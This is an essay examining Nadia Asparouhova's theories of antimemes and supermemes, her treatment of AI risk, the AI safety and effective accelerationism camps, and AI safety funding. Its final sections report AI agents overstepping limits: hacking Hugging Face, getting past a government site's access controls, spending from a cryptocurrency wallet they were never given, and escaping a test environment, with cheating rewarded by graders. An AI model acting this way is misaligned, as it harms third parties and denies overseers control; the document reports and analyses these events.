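Her main example, which she discussed with Jim O'Shaughnessy in Infinite Loops' *Nadia Asparouhova — An Antimemetic Rollercoaster* (2025), is Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged in favour of monarchy. A software conference withdrew his invitation to speak because of his views, which made people curious. More of them turned to his blog around the 2016 election, looking for an explanation of what was happening. For some time they discussed it only with people they trusted, and Asparouhova found that many of her own acquaintances had been reading him without saying so. A New York intellectual scene took him up, then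 Tucker Carlson interviewed him, and the New York Times profiled him.

The private stage of this story supports her theory, but the cancelled talk also generated publicity. Asparouhova accepts that a ban can make an idea more exciting, and says that anyone who wants to hide something should make it forgettable. Disneyland, for example, paints things it wants visitors to overlook in a shade called "go away green".

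Asparouhova has two complaints about group chats. First, people feel safe there, but they bring in links and arguments from public feeds and share them with friends who are inclined to agree. Ideas can then change quickly and strangely, like species on separate islands, which she calls the "memetic Galapagos". Her extreme example is a group of aggrieved people who talked themselves into a plot to kidnap and kill a US governor. Second, the public web loses its more thoughtful contributors. She had noticed that she published less because her friends' reactions were enough for her, and she wrote the book partly to break the habit. wrecka.ge's *Against the Dark Forest* criticises writing about the dark forest for making retreat look like the only real option. That criticism doesn't fairly describe Asparouhova, who wants people to use both private and public spaces.

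It is hard to check how much conversation has moved to private groups, however, because, as Asparouhova points out, outsiders see private messages mostly when they leak or turn up in a court case. Her account of these groups relies heavily on the ones she and her friends belong to.

### Supermemes and AI risk

A supermeme seems as important as an antimeme and spreads as fast as a meme. Asparouhova counts AI risk as one. She gave existential risk from AI as an example to Chokshi, Arbesman and O'Shaughnessy, each time together with the climate crisis, and Shivar lists it in the same cell of the grid.

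She told Arbesman that these ideas all appeal to a deeply held value and predict a global disaster at some unspecified date. People can't put such an idea aside because they worry about what will happen if they ignore it and it turns out to be true. War used to have this effect, usually one war at a time. Now people can choose from many causes, such as climate change or falling birth rates, and they commit to one much as they once rallied to a war.

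In the book she compares supermemes to black holes and writes that they produce a "strange inability to forget". On page 84, which Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* quotes at length, she calls them "intellectual sinkholes" that draw in technologists, academics, artists and activists until little attention is left for anything else. She compares the result to what careerists do to science. In an essay by Kevin Simler that she cites, careerists look like scientists but promote themselves and produce no reliable knowledge. She told Arbesman that supermemes feel very productive to the people working on them, and that she would ask those people what they have actually achieved.

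This is a change of emphasis from *Idea machines*, where she admired EA's power to attract people. In the book she treats that power as the danger. She tells good uses of it from bad ones by asking whether the effort has a definite end. She approves of Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, because it turned a crisis into one specific task. By that standard, an idea machine built on a supermeme could do well if its agenda were concrete enough, though this is an inference from the two works, not her own claim. She has only "medium confidence" in her advice because people may need causes to live for.

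She does not measure what supermemes crowd out. Some people who join a cause would otherwise have worked on something more useful, and others would have done very little. A harder problem is that a real danger with an uncertain date would have every feature on her list. She told Arbesman that part of her wants to recognise the pattern and choose to be immune to it, but she cannot tell from the pattern whether a particular warning is true. Asking for results is a better test, although people who work to prevent a disaster will always struggle to prove that they prevented it.

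The LessWrong forum post *anti memes x risk edition* puts extinction in the opposite category. It cites Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. In 2022 he argued that even people in the field do not take seriously the possibility that humanity won't survive, and two years later he admitted that he still hadn't fully absorbed the risk from AI. Both classifications could be right, since talk of AI risk may spread quickly while few of the people talking about it change what they expect to happen in their own lifetimes.

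### Truth tellers and champions

Supermemes and antimemes are both important ideas, but Asparouhova suggests that people might try forgetting supermemes a little and should keep looking at antimemes for longer than is comfortable. Everyone is a gatekeeper who can decide which ideas to pass on, and she wants people to think about what they want to do with their attention as well as how to protect it.

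Asparouhova emphasises two roles. The first is the truth teller, who says what a group already knows but will not admit, like the child who points out that the emperor has no clothes. Others must believe the truth teller has no agenda, which is why companies pay consultants to say things their own employees could have said. She has often had a similar job herself, as the "interesting person" an organisation brings in from outside.

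A champion keeps people from forgetting again after the consultant leaves. The job takes persistence more than expertise. "Just being annoying" is useful when the problem is forgetting, and lobbyists are paid to do it. Champions also have to pass on what they know, as do congressional staff who stay in Washington when administrations change. Documents help, but Asparouhova learned from open source that many people never read them and that a trusted successor often works better.

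The roles suit two problems that her definition doesn't distinguish. A taboo idea needs someone who can safely say it, and a dull reform needs someone who will keep pushing for it. This is the most useful part of the framework, because a group with a neglected idea can use it to work out what sort of person to look for.

### Does the word explain anything?

Readers who liked the book tended to value it for its language. Shivar wrote that it gives people "the vocabulary to understand what happened" to the internet. In The New Yorker, Lewis-Kraus called it "gestural and shaggy", largely as praise. Barker, in *Antimemetics*, was less impressed. He could list some obvious reasons why ideas fail, such as political pressure, awkwardness and secrecy, and he complained about the book's odd and sometimes spiritual digressions. His one takeaway was that several obstacles can "gang up" on an idea, which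 he felt he already knew.

Critics raised the same objection to Dawkins's memes long ago. Why Evolution Is True's *An evolutionary psychology book that shows the discipline’s value* (2020) argues that calling apple pie with ice cream a meme does not explain its popularity, because people eat it for the taste. Similarly, people put off writing a will because they dislike thinking about death, and the word "antimeme" adds nothing to that explanation.

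Asparouhova goes beyond naming the phenomenon and proposes that people hold ideas back because the ideas seem consequential. Her own grid counts against this, because supermemes seem just as consequential and people can't stop sharing them. The difference is more likely to be in what happens to the speaker, since someone who breaks a taboo may lose friends, while someone who warns of a climate disaster often gains some. That is a good explanation, but it is close to the obvious reasons that Barker listed.

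In *The antimeme is the message of the medium*, Munger accepts that networks and individual resistance matter, but argues that the medium also determines what can spread, a cause Asparouhova leaves out. A thought experiment spreads easily among people who communicate in text, but a post can't convey the whole experience of a street protest or a school dance. Such experiences might fail to spread online even if everyone remembered them and nobody was afraid to mention them.

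The theory is also hard to prove wrong. Asparouhova told Chokshi she thought the antimemetic quality probably belongs to the network around an idea rather than to the idea itself. An idea can then be a meme in one group and an antimeme in another, so the theory seems to fit any outcome. Her account of nuclear energy has this weakness. She says that little changed except people's opinions, and that the climate crisis helped make the subject urgent. But governments had also adopted emissions targets, and gas prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so people had new reasons to reconsider. *Some ideas on (anti)memetics*, a post inspired by the book, says that an earlier attempt to make a science of memes died out in the 2000s because researchers could not agree on basic definitions or on how to study memes.

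Open source funding would make a fair test. Regular reminders should bring in money if companies fail to pay maintainers because they forget about them, but should do little if companies hold back because their competitors would benefit for free. The donations after Heartbleed suggest that forgetting was at least part of the problem, although a security emergency is much more than a reminder.

A broader test would have to classify the ideas in advance. Researchers could ask members of a group to rate each idea by how important it is, how dull it is, and how much saying it aloud would harm them, then check a month later which ideas they had remembered and repeated. If dullness and personal harm predicted the results and perceived importance added nothing, Asparouhova's central claim would be wrong.

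## AI safety and effective accelerationism as rival camps

Asparouhova was already puzzling over AI doom a few years before she called it a supermeme. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Patel asked her what tribes would form around AI. She said it was too early to tell and that AI was still "a big mystery box" to her. To her, AI safety seemed to mean little more than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which has studied the dangers of AI since 2005. She expected other philosophies to develop after more people had used AI.

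She was reasoning by analogy with climate change. In *Mapping out the tribes of climate*, published that November, she began with an outsider's impression that climate was a subject for doomers and went on to describe a range of tribes. She told Patel that MIRI's followers were the equivalent of climate's doomer tribe, which gets the most media attention but does not speak for everyone in the field.

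In May 2022 a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos had already announced a rival online ideology, effective accelerationism (e/acc), which favours faster technological development and opposes restraint driven by fear. The name is a jab at effective altruism. Asparouhova wrote about it at length in *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, Winter 2024). By then Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had taken an interest, and Forbes had revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had left a machine learning job at a large technology company.

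### A cottage field goes public

Asparouhova describes AI safety before ChatGPT as a "cottage research field" that rationalists and effective altruists had kept going for decades. People in technology knew about it and sometimes funded it, but she thinks they did so mostly from "symbolic goodwill", as a financier might support the arts. Rich founders took comfort in knowing that their industry had a philosophical side. That may be true of many donors, but not of the largest, Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a seat on its board.

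After ChatGPT's release, AI safety became what Asparouhova calls an unlikely public face of the argument over AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the "risk of extinction from AI". The field also gained allies with different worries, such as Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who had campaigned against the harms of social media.

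Asparouhova was struck that the people warning about AI were also building it. She compares them with the technologists in Carlota Perez's history of industrial revolutions. In Perez's account, technologists recognise a breakthrough early and develop it for decades, financiers then invest heavily until a bubble bursts, and society works out how to live with the result only afterwards. The technologists advocate for the technology throughout, as programmers did when they fought US export controls on encryption and defended their right to share code across borders. With AI, Asparouhova writes, technologists had become cautious about their own power "before any demonstrable harm has been done".

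Asparouhova suggests three explanations. One is that leaders of the big laboratories had watched the public turn on social media executives and may have decided to make friends with policymakers early. Some observers suspected them of wanting rules that would favour their own companies.

AI safety also attracts people who tend to turn social problems into formal ones. They would rather predict human behaviour with mathematics than from experience. They find AI risk especially frightening, but they also enjoy calculating the danger and designing institutions to contain it.

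Her last explanation is that people in tech wanted reassurance. Venture capital funding had crashed from its 2022 peak, and the best years of software startups were over. If their industry needed regulating, they could at least feel that it was important.

Asparouhova's conversation with Patel suggests a less flattering version of the same idea. She had noticed that AI safety, like climate work, is adjacent to a commercial industry, so people can earn a good salary and feel relevant to their peers while working on a social cause. That is much harder in global poverty work.

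### What e/acc was reacting to

Asparouhova traces e/acc to the tech backlash, the public and political turn against technology companies in the mid to late 2010s. To explain how the industry got into that position, she borrows a distinction from Peter Thiel's *Zero to One* (2014). A definite optimist has a particular future in mind and works to build it. An indefinite optimist expects the future to be better but doesn't know how, so sees no reason to plan.

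She thinks most startups of that period were indefinite. Founders adjusted their products to customer feedback, applied software to one industry after another and assumed that society would benefit. Her small-scale example is Patrick McConlogue, a programmer who in 2013 offered to teach a homeless man named Leo to code. Leo learned, and they built a ridesharing app together. Two years later Leo was still homeless and had stopped coding, and McConlogue had no other plan.

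The 2016 presidential election brought resentment of the tech industry into national politics. People in tech then split into groups with different ideas of what had gone wrong. Some regretted the damage and campaigned for more responsible products, some joined the New Right, and others took up progress studies or San Francisco politics. Asparouhova thinks these groups had all become more definite in their aims. For example, Alphabet's Sidewalk Labs had once promised Toronto a district full of sensors and touchscreens, which it never built, while GrowSF, a political committee that tech workers founded, wants homeless shelters, subway tunnels and bike lanes.

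E/acc came out of late-night voice chats on Twitter early in the pandemic. Many participants worked for large technology companies. The bureaucracy there frustrated them, and they felt everyone around them thought their work was shameful. Verdon wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". E/acc followers call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. The founders said they supported work on making AI safe, which the pseudonymous co-founder Bayeslord called "reliability engineering", but did not want fear to be the main guide.

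Asparouhova admits that e/acc has no agenda and calls it a "cultural mirror" for a change of mood among people who build things, a change she thought was "long overdue". Her praise fits poorly with her use of Thiel, because she admires people who have concrete plans, and by that standard e/acc is as indefinite as the startups it despises. AI safety is the more definite of the two camps, since its members have a specific disaster in mind and a list of projects to prevent it. They are what Thiel's book calls definite pessimists, people who know what they expect and dread it.

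### Missing from the map

Neither camp appears in her later list of the industry's factions. Just before the 2024 election, she and Tim Hwang gathered a small group of funders, writers and academics to discuss what Silicon Valley believes. In American Affairs' *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (Summer 2025), she names seven movements that had formed or survived since the backlash:

- progress
- abundance, a cousin of progress that puts more weight on social well-being
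- the New Right
- American dynamism, which wants to revive manufacturing, defence and public infrastructure
- effective altruism, "a carryover from the early 2010s"
- tech ethicists, who fight algorithmic bias and misinformation
- the network state, a plan to found new countries that begin online

The group could not agree on how to classify them. Its members considered whether each movement trusts exceptional people or wants systems to restrain everyone, whether it prefers to preserve or to innovate, and whether it thinks government basically works. On these measures, AI safety would probably be close to the tech ethicists and e/acc close to American dynamism. Asparouhova does not say why she left out AI safety and e/acc, although she mentions that tech leaders are openly in conflict over AI. She may have counted AI safety as part of EA. Perhaps e/acc had served its purpose as a mood, and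 its followers could now join groups with programmes.

### Is either camp an idea machine?

Asparouhova has not applied her definition of an idea machine to these two camps, so this assessment goes beyond what she wrote. E/acc has an ideology, a community and rich admirers, but no agenda for donors to fund. It's Time to Build had nearly the opposite problem, with money but no clear community. Together, the two could have made a fairly complete idea machine. Something similar happened in 2025, though without the e/acc name, when Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to back candidates who want light regulation of AI.

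AI safety has all the parts of an idea machine, and its funding has grown quickly. Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna mainly fund. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving.

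The other funders are much smaller. Jaan Tallinn funded all $34.3 million of grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the EA Forum, 86% of that was for AI. The fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* gave $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months, to September 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists expected grants for 2026 totalling roughly $1.8 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. The bulletin relies partly on guesses and may count some money twice.

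These figures are easy to confuse with EA's total giving. In a hostile article for Compact, William Thibeau writes that six EA-aligned grantmakers gave $1.25 billion in 2025, a total that covers every cause, including global health and farm animals. He wants Congress to make the networks behind AI companies disclose their grants. Coefficient Giving gave more than $1 billion that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so the AI safety work above accounted for about a third of its giving.

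Even with this much money, AI safety might be a movement in Asparouhova's narrow sense, a campaign for one outcome, and EA might be the idea machine that produced it. AI safety concentrates on a single problem, and EA supplied much of its money, many of its people and the method of ranking causes that made AI a priority.

AI safety is hard to classify as a movement because people in the field don't agree on the outcome. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, while companies that pay for safety research intend to keep building. It is also hard to imagine the field declaring success and closing, though the same is true of climate change, which Asparouhova counts as a movement.

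AI safety now also gets money from outside EA. In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started a fund for alignment research with more than £15 million from a coalition that includes Amazon and Anthropic. It has since raised the total to £27 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also support a smaller research fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. But the field would lose most of its budget without Coefficient Giving, so "a movement fed by EA's machine" is still the better description. That could change if the OpenAI Foundation, which the bulletin expects to give $250 million in 2026, becomes a steady funder.

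The camps also overlap, despite the insults they trade. Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Tallinn's fund recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation. In American Affairs, Asparouhova names both think tanks as advocates of building and moving quickly. Coefficient Giving has also adopted the speed she admired in Fast Grants. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute.

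### Was there really no harm?

Asparouhova's three explanations address why technologists worry, but people can worry for poor reasons about something truly dangerous. She does not claim to have refuted anyone, and moves on with the phrase "regardless of motivations". But she treats the two camps' psychology differently. In her account, a need for reassurance makes the AI safety camp's belief look suspect, while e/acc engineers who want to stop feeling ashamed are recovering their spirits.

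Asparouhova's argument that the caution was strange depends more on her claim that AI had not yet caused harm. That claim was too broad even in 2024, because researchers such as Timnit Gebru, whom Asparouhova quotes as a critic of e/acc, had spent years studying the harm that existing AI systems do. Asparouhova presumably meant the kind of harm that AI safety researchers feared, in which a system acts on its own against its makers' wishes.

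By late 2026 there were examples of that too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases on a page that OpenAI set up after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Most happened in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. One model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from the wallet to complete a task. In its written reasoning, the model had questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

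These incidents don't disprove what Asparouhova wrote about 2023, but they make the early caution look much less odd. AI agents took unauthorised actions, as people had predicted, though the known damage is a long way from extinction. Bengio's explanation for the Hugging Face hack fits e/acc's talk of reliability engineering. He thinks automated graders rewarded successful cheating during training because they failed to detect it, and engineers can look for such a fault. The incidents give less support to e/acc's larger claim that people learn about a technology by using it, because someone has to notice a mistake to learn from it, and OpenAI often took months to do so.

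### Caution during a boom

A slump cannot explain why OpenAI became more cautious in 2026, when AI companies' revenue was growing at an unprecedented rate, according to Coefficient Giving. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Asparouhova could reply that she was describing the wider industry in 2023, when most startups were struggling. Her explanation may hold for that year, but it doesn't explain why the worry continued after the slump ended.

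Strategy is a better explanation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Shared limits would also protect OpenAI from falling behind less careful competitors. However, the company says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, "at a real competitive cost". A pause that puts a company at a disadvantage is better evidence of sincerity than a blog post, though so far the only account of the disadvantage is OpenAI's own.

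Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* offers a harsher version of the strategy explanation, which it calls "safety-washing", in which company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build it first. But a former OpenAI researcher told the magazine that the company set a much lower bar for publishing claims about AI's benefits than about its dangers. If frightening the public were simply good for business, OpenAI would have had less reason to be so careful about publishing the dangers.

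The habit of formalising social problems that Asparouhova describes fits the 2026 proposal surprisingly well. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, to track how far machines surpass people, although how far they should is a political question. Evaluators at Tallinn's fund similarly enter a "marginal utility function" for each applicant, and software simulates many ways to divide the money between them. Asparouhova identified a real style of thinking, but she does not examine whether it produces bad decisions.

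### Self-interest and insularity

In *Effective obfuscation*, published in her newsletter Citation Needed, Molly White argues that EA and e/acc both put a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's usual greed. In her view, each can justify nearly anything its followers want to do because the benefits or disasters they imagine are so large. Both also assume that superhuman AI is coming soon, which she says draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as artists and badly paid data workers.

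White and Asparouhova agree that e/acc is a response to the backlash. Asparouhova sees it as a sign that technologists have regained their ambition, while White thinks Andreessen's 2023 manifesto shows a rich investor who misses the days when everyone admired founders and nobody got in their way. White's reading is more convincing about Andreessen, who had a lot to lose from regulation, than about an engineer who joined a late-night chat because he hated his job. White concedes that some effective altruists do give away much of their income and live modestly. Her argument has the same limit as Asparouhova's, because a person with money at stake can still be right about AI.

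White also objects to reducing the debate to two sides. Asparouhova made much the same point about climate in 2022, and her New Atlantis essay would have been better if she had applied it to AI. She mentions Gebru and Harris, but she presents Gebru mainly as someone who finds e/acc exhausting and Harris mainly as an ally of AI safety.

The safety field's insularity is a more serious worry than anyone's motives. Its researchers have largely built their own institutions outside universities. They publish on forums such as LessWrong, train newcomers in their own programmes and rely on a small circle of EA-aligned funders. Many are also friends, housemates or partners. This lets them work quickly, but Transformer, which is itself mainly funded by Coefficient Giving, warns that they can mistake groupthink for truth. It cites researchers who compare studies of "scheming" by AI systems to the ape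 language research of the 1970s, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into the animals' behaviour.

The comparison applies less to OpenAI's incidents, since a payment from someone else's wallet needs little interpretation. But some of the outside scrutiny of those incidents comes from the same community. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, helped conduct an independent investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood. Greenblatt is independent of OpenAI, which matters most for finding out what happened. People who doubt the whole field would have more reason to trust the findings if someone outside the field had also checked them.
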